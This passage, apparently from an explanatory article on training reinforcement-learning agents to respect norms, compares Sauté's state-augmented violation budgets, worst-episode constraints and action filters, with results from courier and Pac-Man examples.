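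Sauté, the method proposed in that paper, adds the remaining allowance to the state, so the agent's choices can depend on how many violations it has left. It is meant to keep nearly every episode within the limit, not just the average. In the same test, its average score was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no violations. The task reward fell only from 2.91 to 2.81. Adding the remaining allowance to the state would also solve the problem of the courier that was allowed one violation per trip but had no record of those it had already committed.

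Another option is to limit the average violation score over the worst episodes instead of over all of them. An agent trained this way had an average score of 1.02. At least nine in ten of its episodes had no violations, but about one in a hundred still scored 39 or more.

### Blocking forbidden actions

If a norm is absolute and the program can recognise a violation before it happens, the designer needs neither a penalty nor a limit. Removing the shortcut from the courier's list of actions prevents every violation from the first day of training. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing requirements directly whenever the structure of the problem allows it, because direct enforcement keeps a model compliant if it starts out that way.

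In the Pac-Man experiments, however, agents played badly if the filter was added only after training, and agents that had trained with it broke the norm once it was removed. A designer who uses a filter should therefore use it both during and after training, or train with a penalty as well.

Many norms also can't be written as a list of forbidden actions. A program can close a street to the courier, but it can't remove "hitting a pedestrian" from the available actions, because the same turn of the wheel is harmless on an empty road. To block collisions, it would need to predict them, including those that become unavoidable several seconds before impact. Where the program can't predict collisions reliably, the agent still has to learn from penalties which situations to avoid.
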